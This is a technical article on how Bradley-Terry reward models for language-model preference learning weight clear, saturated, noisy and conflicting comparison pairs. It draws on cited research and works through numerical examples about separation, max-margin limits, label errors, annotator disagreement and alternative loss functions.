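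The same thing happens to chess ratings when one group of players wins every game against another. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Ford with proving in 1957 that the best-fitting ratings are all finite if and only if the players can't be divided into two such groups. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, gave conditions for logistic regression in general and distinguished three cases. Under complete separation, the fit gives every recorded result a probability of 1. Under quasi-complete separation, it does so for only some results. Under overlap, every fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

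In the middle case, Butler and Whelan first remove the games whose results have a fitted probability of 1, then estimate the remaining ratings from the games that are left. Suppose Anna and Ben have played ten games of chess against each other and won five each. Carl has lost ten games to Anna and one to Ben, and has never won. The fit gives Anna and Ben infinite leads over Carl and rates the two of them as equals. Anna's ten wins over Carl rank her above him but don't affect her rating relative to Ben's.

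### Which pairs determine the limit?

Although the weights grow without limit on separable data, their direction can settle, and the direction alone determines how a linear model ranks responses. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent turns towards the same direction from any starting point, provided that the learning rate is constant and small enough. After t steps, the weights are

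w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction: among all weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing this way has the largest possible smallest gap. The pairs with a gap of exactly 1 under ŵ are the support vectors. Since ŵ is a weighted sum of their feature differences alone, removing any other pair leaves the limit unchanged.

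The reason is that when the gap d is large, the loss gives a pair an error weight close to e^(−d). Suppose two pairs have gaps that stay in a ratio of 1 to 3 as the model's weights grow.

| Gaps | Error weights | Ratio of the error weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.27 and 0.047 | 6 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.12 and 0.0025 | 48 |
| 4 and 12 | 0.018 and 0.000006 | 2,900 |
| 8 and 24 | 0.0003 and 0.00000000004 | 9 million |

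If the second pair has the larger gap because its feature difference is three times as long, its push is multiplied by three, but this soon makes no difference.

A dataset of twelve comparisons illustrates the size of this effect. Ten have a feature difference of (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and one has a much larger difference, (3, 0). The shortest weight vector that gives all twelve a gap of at least 1 is (1, 1). The table tracks gradient descent on the summed loss, starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.1.

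| Steps | Weight on the first feature | Weight on the second feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 13 |
| 310 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 1.25 |
| 10 million | 16.1 | 13.8 | 1.17 |

The pair at (3, 0) contributes almost a quarter of the first step on its feature. By step 310, its error weight has fallen to about 3 in 100 million, and deleting the pair from the start would change the first weight at step 1,000 by less than 0.001. The advantage that the ten identical pairs have in numbers also fades, but much more slowly. Deleting nine of them wouldn't change the limit, but deleting the single pair at (0, 1) would change the limit from (1, 1) to (1, 0).

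Under the theorem, the pairs that stop mattering are those with large reward gaps, which are not necessarily the pairs people find clear. Because the correct and faulty programs are so close together, the same weights will usually give them a much smaller gap than the refusal and the harmful answer. The program pair is therefore more likely to be a support vector, although the verdicts on both pairs are obvious. A pair that differs only in a feature no other pair covers is always a support vector, however clear it is.

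### Do real reward models reach this limit?

The proof assumes separable data, very long training, no penalty on large weights, plain gradient descent and fixed features. Most reward models meet few of these conditions.

Whether a reward model can rank every training pair correctly depends on how much of the network developers train. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, used reward models built on Pythia-1.4B, whose final scoring layer has about 2,000 weights. A linear layer of that size can usually separate up to about 4,000 pairs with random labels. Real labels aren't random, but in a set of 80,000 pairs many verdicts could have gone either way, so training the final layer alone is unlikely to rank them all as recorded. Training every layer lets a model fit far more pairs. Razin, Lin and colleagues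 (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model this way, based on Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. It correctly ranked every training pair and 98% of the test pairs. But a fixed rule determined every label in that task, whereas wrong and conflicting labels in human data usually prevent such a fit.

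Automatic judges can bring real datasets closer to the separable case. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common procedure in which a judge picks the best of N sampled responses to a prompt and a program pairs it with a random one from the rest. If the judge follows a fixed scoring rule, the better of two responses wins every time they are paired, even if it is only slightly better. A model with no limit on its scores can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between its scores for any such pair.

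The problem goes away if the program draws the rejected response separately, because the weaker response can then be recorded as the winner. By the formula that Pukdee and colleagues derive, with N = 4 the best available response beats a median one in eight of every nine records that contain both, so the gap stops growing at log 8, or about 2.1. The two responses and the judge's opinion of them are the same in both procedures, so whether the pair saturates depends on how the program draws the rejected response.

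Long training is a harder condition to meet. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as 1/log t. They trained an image classifier for thousands of epochs, whereas reward models usually get one or two. In the example with twelve pairs, the ratio of the weights is still 1.7 after 310 steps, about as many steps as one pass through 80,000 real comparisons takes in batches of 256.

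| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

After 50 epochs, the network still misclassified 4% of its training images, so it had not even reached the separable phase. Later, its validation error fell slightly while its validation loss kept rising. The theory predicts this because growing weights also increase the loss on examples the model still gets wrong. A reward model trained for that long would probably become overconfident in the same way.

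A penalty on large weights, which many training programs include, keeps the solution finite. If developers add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average loss over N pairs, the gradient is zero at

w = (1/λN) Σ (1 − σ(d)) x.

Each pair then contributes to the fitted weights in proportion to its error weight and its feature difference. Take two pairs that differ in the same direction, with gaps of 2 and 6. The clearer pair contributes a sixteenth as much as the other, because its error weight is 48 times smaller but its feature difference is three times as long. At gaps of 4 and 12, it would contribute about a thousandth as much. Saturated pairs therefore still contribute little, but the support vectors alone no longer determine the solution. Soudry and colleagues note that this solution generally doesn't have the maximum margin.

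The choice of optimiser also matters. In their experiments, adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the limit, but Adam had not converged to the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs on a simple dataset. Many reward models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

Finally, a reward model's representations rarely stay fixed during training. Razin and colleagues apply the theorem to a simplified reward model with fixed representations, but in the models that Hong and colleagues tracked, the gaps widened almost entirely because the representations changed. Pukdee and colleagues kept them fixed in one experiment by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. The theorem describes such a model best, although any finite training run would still stop short of the limit.

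### How common is saturation?

Individual pairs can saturate even if the dataset is far from separable. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) ran two published reward models on the 8,552 test pairs of an Anthropic preference dataset and tallied the probabilities each model gave to the response the human chose.

| Probability of the human choice | Nemotron 70B | DeBERTa |
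|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 1,184 | 22 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 363 | 62 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 3,636 | 7,037 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1,574 | 1,264 |
| 0.99 and above | 1,795 | 167 |

Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave the human choice a probability of at least 99% on 21% of the pairs. OpenAssistant's much smaller DeBERTa model did so on only 2% of the same pairs. Whether a pair is saturated therefore depends heavily on the model, even though its clarity to people does not change.

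If Nemotron continued training on these pairs, the 1,795 saturated ones would have a combined error weight of at most 18, while the 1,184 in the top row would have at least 1,125. Some of the top-row pairs may be mislabeled, and Nemotron may be wrong about others. Either way, the saturated pairs would contribute very little to the next training step.

### Saturated pairs still constrain the fit

A pair that has little effect on the next training step can still be needed, because its error weight rises again if other pairs start to narrow its reward gap. Suppose a reward model has one feature for refusing dangerous requests and another for detail. In most training pairs, the responses differ only in detail and the more detailed one wins, so the feature difference is x = (0, 1). In a few pairs, a brief refusal beats a detailed harmful answer, so x = (1, −1).

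Suppose training has reached a weight of 8 on refusal and 4 on detail. Both kinds of pair then have a gap of 4 and an error weight of 0.018. If only the weight on detail rises, the gap of the refusal pairs shrinks and their error weight grows, to 0.12 when the weight on detail is 6 and 0.50 when it is 8 and the two responses tie.

In a real training run, the refusal pairs would raise the weight on refusal long before the tie, so the model would never reach it. The pairs have little effect while the model ranks them correctly by a wide margin, but a strong effect when that margin shrinks.

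The effect of removing these pairs depends on when developers remove them. If they leave the pairs out from the start, the weight on refusal stays at zero while the weight on detail still reaches at least 4 over the same number of steps, so the model scores the harmful answer at least four points above the refusal. If they drop the pairs only after the weight on refusal has reached 8 and the weight on detail has reached 4, the ranking stays correct until the weight on detail passes 8. Getting there from 4 takes about fifty times as many steps as getting from 0 to 4. Developers could therefore skip saturated pairs for a while to save computation, but the pairs' small error weights don't show that the model never needed them. Skipping them is riskier in a real network, where updates from other pairs change the shared layers and a penalty may shrink the weight on refusal.

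The chess example has a similar hidden dependence. Anna's ten wins over Carl had no effect on her rating relative to Ben's, because Carl had never beaten either of them. If Ben now loses a single game to Carl, all the ratings become finite, and Anna's fitted chance of beating Ben rises from 50% to 58%, although the two haven't played again. Without her ten wins over Carl, it would stay at 50%.

### Near-certain preferences affect other predictions

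A saturated pair also matters through its fitted gap, because gaps add up. If responses i, j and k answer the same prompt, the gap between i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j. In terms of probabilities, the odds multiply:

odds(i beats j) = odds(i beats k) × odds(k beats j).

Xu and Kankanhalli examine what this means when some probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In their example, i beats k with a probability of 0.99 and k beats j with a probability of 0.02. Multiplying the odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 49, gives odds of 99 to 49 that i beats j, or a probability of 0.67. Two models that fit the preference between i and k to within about one percentage point can disagree widely about how likely i is to beat j.

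| P(i beats k) | Gap between i and k | P(i beats j) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.995 |

The paper gives 0.96 for the last row and 0.95 when it returns to the example, but its formula gives 0.995. The published example may have an extra digit, since a probability of 0.999 for the first preference would give 0.95. The effect is larger with the correct figure of 0.995.

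The rate at which the predicted probability changes is

p_ij(1 − p_ij) / [p_ik(1 − p_ik)],

where p_ij is the probability that i beats j. At the original values the rate is 22, so a tiny increase in the first probability raises the prediction by 22 times as much. For the rate to be this high, the first preference must be near-certain while the prediction is not. That happens when i and j both clearly beat k, or both clearly lose to it, like two grandmasters who have never met but have both played the same novice.

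If all combinations of the two known probabilities are equally likely, the rate exceeds 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. But reward models don't produce all probabilities equally often. Nemotron's probabilities fell outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 for 57% of the test pairs and DeBERTa's for 18%, compared with the 20% that equal weighting assumes.

On the scale of scores, widening the gap between i and k by one point widens the gap between i and j by one point, whatever the starting values. A change in probability from 0.9801 to 0.9999 is a change of more than five points in the score gap. It looks minor only because probabilities compress large gaps. In practice, the data are rarely enough to locate a preference within this range. If the true probability were 0.9801, a hundred verdicts would contain no losses about 13% of the time, so they could look the same as verdicts from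 a preference of 0.9999.

Datasets that mostly compare very good responses with very bad ones are exposed to this problem. To rank two good responses, the model has to subtract one large, uncertain gap from another. Pukdee and colleagues reach a related conclusion about pairs made from the best and worst of N responses. As N grows, the comparisons concentrate on a few extreme pairs, and comparisons in the middle of the range become rare. In the worst case, two reward functions can then agree closely on the training comparisons but differ much more on others.

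Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken near-certain preferences, which losses with a finite target do.

### Does the sensitivity appear in trained models?

To test this, Xu and Kankanhalli created datasets of preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. How often the second beat the third varied across datasets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. No dataset compared the first animal with the third. Xu and Kankanhalli then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each dataset for one epoch with DPO, using three random seeds, and asked each trained model 200 times which of two animals it preferred.

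The trained models' preference between the first and third animals shifted from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. A second language model, Zephyr 7B, behaved similarly. The models were less sensitive when the first animal beat the second in only half of the pairs, which suggests that the near-certain preference contributed to the sensitivity.

The experiment is a weak test of the formula, though. With the first preference at 0.99, the formula predicts that the first animal's probability of beating the third is 0 if the second never beats the third, 0.84 if it does so 5% of the time, and 0.92 if it does so 10% of the time. The predicted probability changes faster than the second animal's share of wins over the third only when that share is below about 9%, and only two of the 21 values tested are that low. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the large swings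 occurred outside the sensitive region, and suggest that existing biases in the language models or difficulties in optimisation may be responsible.

The way preferences were measured may also contribute. In DPO, the reward gap between two answers equals a constant β times the change in the log odds of generating one rather than the other. With β = 0.1, as in this experiment, a gap of 0.2 changes those log odds by 2. If 55% of the labels favour dogs over cats and the fit is exact, a model that started out indifferent would name dogs 88% of the time. The sampled answers can therefore shift much more than the fitted preferences, even if no preference in the data is close to certain.

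A second test used the Nemotron reward model without training it further. In one of Anthropic's pairs, a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. The chosen response asks why the user wants to know, and the rejected one gives long, harmful advice. Xu and Kankanhalli wrote a variant of the chosen response that adds "I'm not sure I want to tell you", and a much shorter variant of the rejected response.

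| Comparison | Probability that the first response wins |
|---|---|
| Original question against long harmful answer | 0.9993 |
| Question with added sentence against long harmful answer | 0.9820 |
| Original question against short harmful answer | 0.9526 |
| Question with added sentence against short harmful answer | 0.4378 |

The added sentence lowers the response's score by 3.3 points. The response's probability of beating the long answer barely changes, because it still leads by 4 points, but the short harmful answer now scores slightly higher than it does. This is a failure of the reward model, but it isn't evidence that training is sensitive to clear pairs, because the model scores each response separately and its probabilities must follow the formula.

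### Sensitivity to a probability and influence of a label

A rate of 22 describes how fast one prediction changes as another fitted probability changes. It doesn't mean that each verdict on the clear pair has 22 times the usual influence, because influence also depends on how far a single verdict moves that fitted probability. When the preference is near-certain, it usually moves very little.

Suppose i has won 99 of 100 comparisons with k in one dataset and 50 of 100 in another. The probability that k beats j is fixed at 0.02 in the first and 0.669 in the second. The predicted probability that i beats j is 0.669 in both, but its sensitivity to the probability that i beats k is 22 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

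| Change to the comparisons between i and k | P(i beats j), 99 wins to 1 loss | P(i beats j), 50 wins to 50 losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Remove one win | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| Turn one win into a loss | 0.500 | 0.660 |
| Remove one loss | 1.000 | 0.673 |

As in the earlier example of a hundred verdicts on one pair, removing a win at 99 to 1 has about half the effect it has at 50 to 50, even though the sensitivity is 25 times as high, while reversing a win has about 19 times the effect. Removing the only loss now also makes the model certain about a pair that nobody has compared.

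## What happens when labels are wrong or comparisons conflict?

Suppose a hundred pairs each compare a short answer with a long formatted plan, and the plan is recorded as the winner in 60 of them. If the model's features don't distinguish these pairs from one another, the fitted reward gap is log(60/40), or about 0.4. Four quite different situations could have produced the records behind this apparent mild preference for plans.

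Annotators might prefer a plan to a short answer in 60 of 100 comparisons for several reasons. The two answers may be about equally good, so annotators choose almost at random. The plan may always be better, but careless annotators pick the wrong answer 40% of the time. Annotators may have different values, with 60% firmly preferring plans and 40% firmly preferring short answers. Or annotators may agree on every pair, because a plan suits 60 of the questions and a short answer suits the other 40, but the model can't represent the difference between the two groups of questions.

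| Cause | Same judge, asked again | Other careful judges, same pair | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | may switch | split | slight |
| Careless label | usually corrects it | mostly agree | any |
| Different values | repeats the choice | split | often strong |
| Difference the model can't represent | repeats the choice | agree | often strong |

A dataset with one binary label per pair contains none of this extra information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) shows part of the problem by giving each prompt its own noise scale s, so that A beats B with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/s). Doubling both the reward gap and s leaves every probability unchanged, so even unlimited binary choices can't establish whether two responses are close in quality or the judgments are noisy.

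*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input, including the annotator's identity, momentary mistakes and the instructions. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH-RLHF), annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in another. A model trained on both parts has no input that shows which instruction applied.

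Many reward models for robots and games score a short stretch of behaviour by adding up the rewards of its steps, so they can't represent a preference between two stretches with the same total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1. Two stretches of two steps both total −2, although one contains only optimal moves and the other only bad ones. The model therefore predicts that people will choose each stretch half the time, no matter how consistently they choose the optimal one.

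*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the reference reward 60% and 55% of the time in two robot-control datasets. Random clicking would contradict it about half the time, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 60% figure. People may have been judging something that the reference reward doesn't measure.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF. Given only the text, all ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Adding response length, signs of refusal, toxicity and the similarity between prompt and response raised the best score to 0.84. A program can calculate all four features from the same text, so some of the apparent ambiguity came from information the models had failed to extract.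 Better training might have achieved the same improvement without the extra features.

### Label errors limit the reward gap

Suppose careful judges would all pick the same winner in a large group of clear pairs, but annotators accidentally reverse a share e of the labels at random. The best fit matches the observed win rate of 1 − e, so the reward gap settles at

log((1 − e)/e).

The gap settles at 2.9 when the label error rate, e, is 5%, and at 4.6 when it is 1%. Without errors, the gap would keep growing and the pairs would saturate. At the settled gap, each correct label keeps an error weight of e, and each reversed label has a weight of 1 − e.

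At a reward gap of 4, a reversed label has an error weight of 0.98 and a correct one has 0.018, so one reversed label pulls the gap down about as strongly as 55 correct labels push it up. With a 5% error rate, there are only 19 correct labels for each reversed one, so the gap shrinks until the two effects balance at about 2.9.

If careful judges pick the better response with probability p and each label is flipped with probability e, the observed win rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The table shows how errors change the fitted gap.

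| True gap | Fitted gap, 1% errors | Fitted gap, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 7 | 4.51 | 2.93 |

Random errors barely affect ambiguous pairs but greatly shrink the reward gaps of clear ones. They don't reverse the order of any pair as long as the error rate e is below one half, because the observed win rate stays on the same side of 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a similar theoretical conclusion from Im and Li, that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

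These figures assume that each kind of pair has its own gap. When clear and ambiguous pairs share a parameter, errors on the clear pairs also distort the model's fit to the ambiguous ones. Suppose a model has one feature with a true weight of 1. Half the pairs have a feature difference of 1, so the better response wins 73% of the time. The other half have a difference of 6, so the better response wins 99.75% of the time.

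| Labels reversed at random | Fitted weight | Gap, ordinary pairs | Gap, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 5% of ordinary pairs | 0.93 | 0.93 | 5.6 |
| 5% of clear pairs | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 5% of both | 0.53 | 0.53 | 3.2 |

Label errors on the clear pairs alone cut the weight almost in half. The model then predicts that the better response wins 63% of the ordinary comparisons, although it wins 73% of them according to their labels, which are correct. Label errors on the ordinary pairs have much less effect, because a weight of 1 already predicts that the worse response will win many of those comparisons.

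Errors that follow a pattern add up across pairs. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer response, the model learns to reward length.

### Can a network memorise wrong labels?

The limit on the gap holds only while the model can't tell the pairs with reversed labels from the others. But every pair has some distinctive wording, which a flexible network can use to fit the wrong label. Once it does, the reversed labels no longer limit the gaps on correctly labeled pairs.

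How quickly this happens depends on how distinctive the pair is. Suppose training has given a group of clear pairs a gap of 4, so a pair with a reversed label has a gap of −4, and suppose this pair's feature difference has a component that no other pair shares. If that component has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first visit raises the pair's gap by about 0.1, and the gap takes about 50 visits to reach zero. If the component has length 5, two visits are enough, because the effect of a visit grows with the square of the length. This calculation holds the shared weights fixed.

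One or two passes through the data therefore give a reward model little time to memorise labels unless the pairs are very distinctive. Earlier results are consistent with this. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, many wrongly labelled pairs still had negative gaps after training. Min and colleagues trained for four epochs, and error weight was then a poor guide to which labels they had reversed. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns, which a language model can later exploit to score well without writing better answers.

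Accuracy on new pairs may not reveal the problem. If 5% of new labels are also wrong, a model that ranks every clear pair correctly agrees with 95% of the labels whether its gaps are 2.9 or 8. Its average loss is 0.20 with gaps of 2.9 and 0.40 with gaps of 8, because each wrong label adds a loss roughly equal to the gap. Label smoothing prevents overly large gaps by building a limit into the loss.

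### Conflicting pairs share one gap

Labels can conflict even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a dataset contains two equally common kinds of pair, with true reward gaps of 3 and 0.2, but the model represents both with the same feature difference and so has to give them the same gap. The better response wins 95% of the time in the first kind and 55% in the second, so the best fit matches the average win rate of 75%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1.

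| True gap, clearer kind | Its win rate | Fitted gap | Average of the two true gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.11 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.22 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.24 | 5.1 |

The clearer pairs have a large effect, since the fitted gap would be 0.2 without them. But raising their true gap from 3 to 10 adds only 0.13 to the fitted gap. Each verdict counts once, and a response can't win more than 100% of its comparisons, so once a preference is clear, making it stronger barely changes the fit.

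This loss can rank the wrong response first. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, while 20% have low incomes and badly need the information. Content about the grant then wins 20% of its comparisons and scores 1.4 points lower than the other content. If leaving it out benefits each high-income user by 1 and harms each low-income user by 10, the average user is worse off by 1.2. The fitted gap would still be 1.4 points if the harm to each low-income user were 1,000.

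Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if comparisons are drawn uniformly from all possible pairs and the model can give each response any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses. By contrast, fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average utility, which also reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another.

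### The fit depends on which responses are in the data

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. Consider three answers to the question about sleeping better: a long plan, a short answer, and the same short answer with one piece of bad advice added. Suppose 95% of judges prefer the original short answer to the flawed one, 55% prefer the plan to the original, and 60% prefer the plan to the flawed one. The last two figures are close because most judges who dislike plans will accept the bad advice to avoid a plan.

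No set of scores reproduces all three win rates. The first and last together imply that the plan should beat the flawed answer 96% of the time, not 60%. The best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears.

| Responses in the data | Plan's score minus short answer's | Predicted share preferring the plan |
|---|---|---|
| All three equally common | −0.37 | 41% |
| Flawed answer a tenth as common as the others | +0.13 | 53% |
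| Plan ten times as common as the others | +0.07 | 52% |

When all three comparisons are equally common, the clear comparison between the two short answers makes the model rank the sound one above the plan, even though most judges prefer the plan. Making that comparison less common restores the judges' order. Raising the sound answer's win rate over the flawed one from 95% to 99.9% would lower the predicted share preferring the plan only from 41% to 39%.

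Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this dependence is general. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives each response the correct average win rate against the responses in the data, but not necessarily against any particular one. If no set of scores can match every win rate, changing how often the responses appear can change the gaps between fitted scores, even with unlimited data. They instead propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner directly. With enough data and capacity, its predictions don't depend on which pairs developers sampled.

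The example also shows how annotators could gain by voting dishonestly, a risk that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With all three answers equally common, supporters of the plan could vote for the flawed answer over the sound one. If this lowered the sound answer's win rate against the flawed one below 70%, the plan would rank first.

The sample can change the gaps even when scores fit the data exactly, as in the best-of-N procedure of Pukdee and colleagues with a separately drawn rejected response. If no single response is common, the fitted gap between two responses is about

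(N − 1) log(F/F′),

where F and F′ are the shares of sampled responses that each one beats. Suppose N is 4 and the sample contains a hundred responses, of which the better one beats 60 and the weaker one 50. The gap is 0.55. If developers add 50 responses that fall between the two in quality, the better one beats 110 of 150 and the weaker one still beats 50, so the gap rises to 2.4. Neither response has changed, and the judge's opinion of them hasn't either.

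### How much do annotators disagree?

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data show how much developers' filtering can change the apparent agreement between annotators. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie, so they had to record a slight preference between responses of equal quality.

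Agreement on the raw votes was 0.489 by weighted Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives more weight to large disagreements. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar votes for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs whose remaining votes still spanned more than two points, which raised agreement to 0.843. Excluding the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, such as one with votes of −1, −1 and 1, raised it to 0.878.

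The last two figures describe the filtered votes, not how well annotators agree, because the filters select for agreement. Filtering also leaves fewer ambiguous pairs in the reward model's training data and makes the labels look more consistent than the original votes were.

The second response won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured the response they read last. A standard reward model scores each response separately, without information about the order. If the order was random, a position bias would act much like random label errors and reduce the score gap in pairs where one response is clearly better.

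Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at individual votes in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other, so one annotator's strong preference doesn't guarantee that a pair has a clear winner.

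The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement. More than one could apply to a pair.

| Possible reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

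The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the reasons from the responses. If an annotator clicked carelessly on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result would look like a disagreement about length. Experience doesn't seem to remove disagreement. *Beyond Binary Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Alipour and colleagues in which even experienced moderators often disagreed about the same content.

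Developers often combine several votes by majority before training, which removes most random mistakes but also exaggerates the majority's preference when annotators really disagree. If each of five annotators has an independent 5% chance of error on a clear pair, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, and the limit on the reward gap rises from 2.9 to 6.8. If 60% of annotators prefer one response because of their values, the majority of five picks it 68% of the time, and the gap rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

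Zhang and colleagues' reward models show a similar effect. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79%, compared with 67% for a model trained on every vote. For both models, treating a small score gap as a sign that annotators were strongly divided did slightly worse than guessing on both datasets. One likely reason is that gaps are also small when annotators agree that neither response is better. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response identified divided pairs somewhat better, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.65.

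Evidence on how agreement varies with preference strength is limited. Khorasani and colleagues held out one vote at a time in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data and compared it with the others, counting only cases in which all the other annotators had chosen the same response.

| Average strength among the other annotators (1 to 3) | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
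| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues note that the test leaves out cases in which the other annotators were divided, so these figures don't mean that everyone agrees about strong preferences. Filtering may also explain the perfect scores. If Nvidia dropped pairs whose votes spanned more than two points, as it did for HelpSteer2-Preference, a dissenting vote would have been impossible in the last two rows. Two votes that average above 1.5 must include a 2 or a 3, and any vote for the other response would be at least three points away from that vote.

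Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts it at 1.4% for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for the original HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If these were random errors on clear pairs, they would limit reward gaps to 4.2, 3.3, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively.

The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF is hard to reconcile with how well models predict the dataset's labels. If 39% of the labels were unpredictable errors, the highest possible ROC-AUC would be about 0.70, even if all the errors fell on pairs whose labels were coin flips and every other label was correct. Oprea and Bâra report values up to 0.84, so the estimate probably counts many predictable preferences as errors.

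Error rates alone also don't explain which datasets produce good reward models. Wang and colleagues cite work that attributes poor accuracy on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category to noisy labels. Llama 3 70B models trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer scored at most 60% in that category, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Yet the estimated error rate for the original HelpSteer is only 3.6%, so unless that estimate is far too low, something other than wrong labels limited its model's accuracy.

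## How do other loss functions change the weighting?

The error weight 1 − σ(d) is specific to the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who wants clear pairs to count for more, or wrong labels to count for less, can choose a different loss. For any loss that depends only on the reward gap d, a training step changes the parameters by the learning rate times ∇d times the rate at which the loss falls as d grows. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, that rate is the error weight. The table gives the rate for seven losses. For the two losses that use a strength rating, the values apply when annotators rated the winner "much better" (m = 3).

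| Loss | Formula | d = −4 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(d) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | 54.6 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| Squared error, target gap of 2 | ½(d − 2)² | 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Target margin | −log σ(d − 3) | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Strength-scaled | −3 log σ(d) | 2.95 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.054 |
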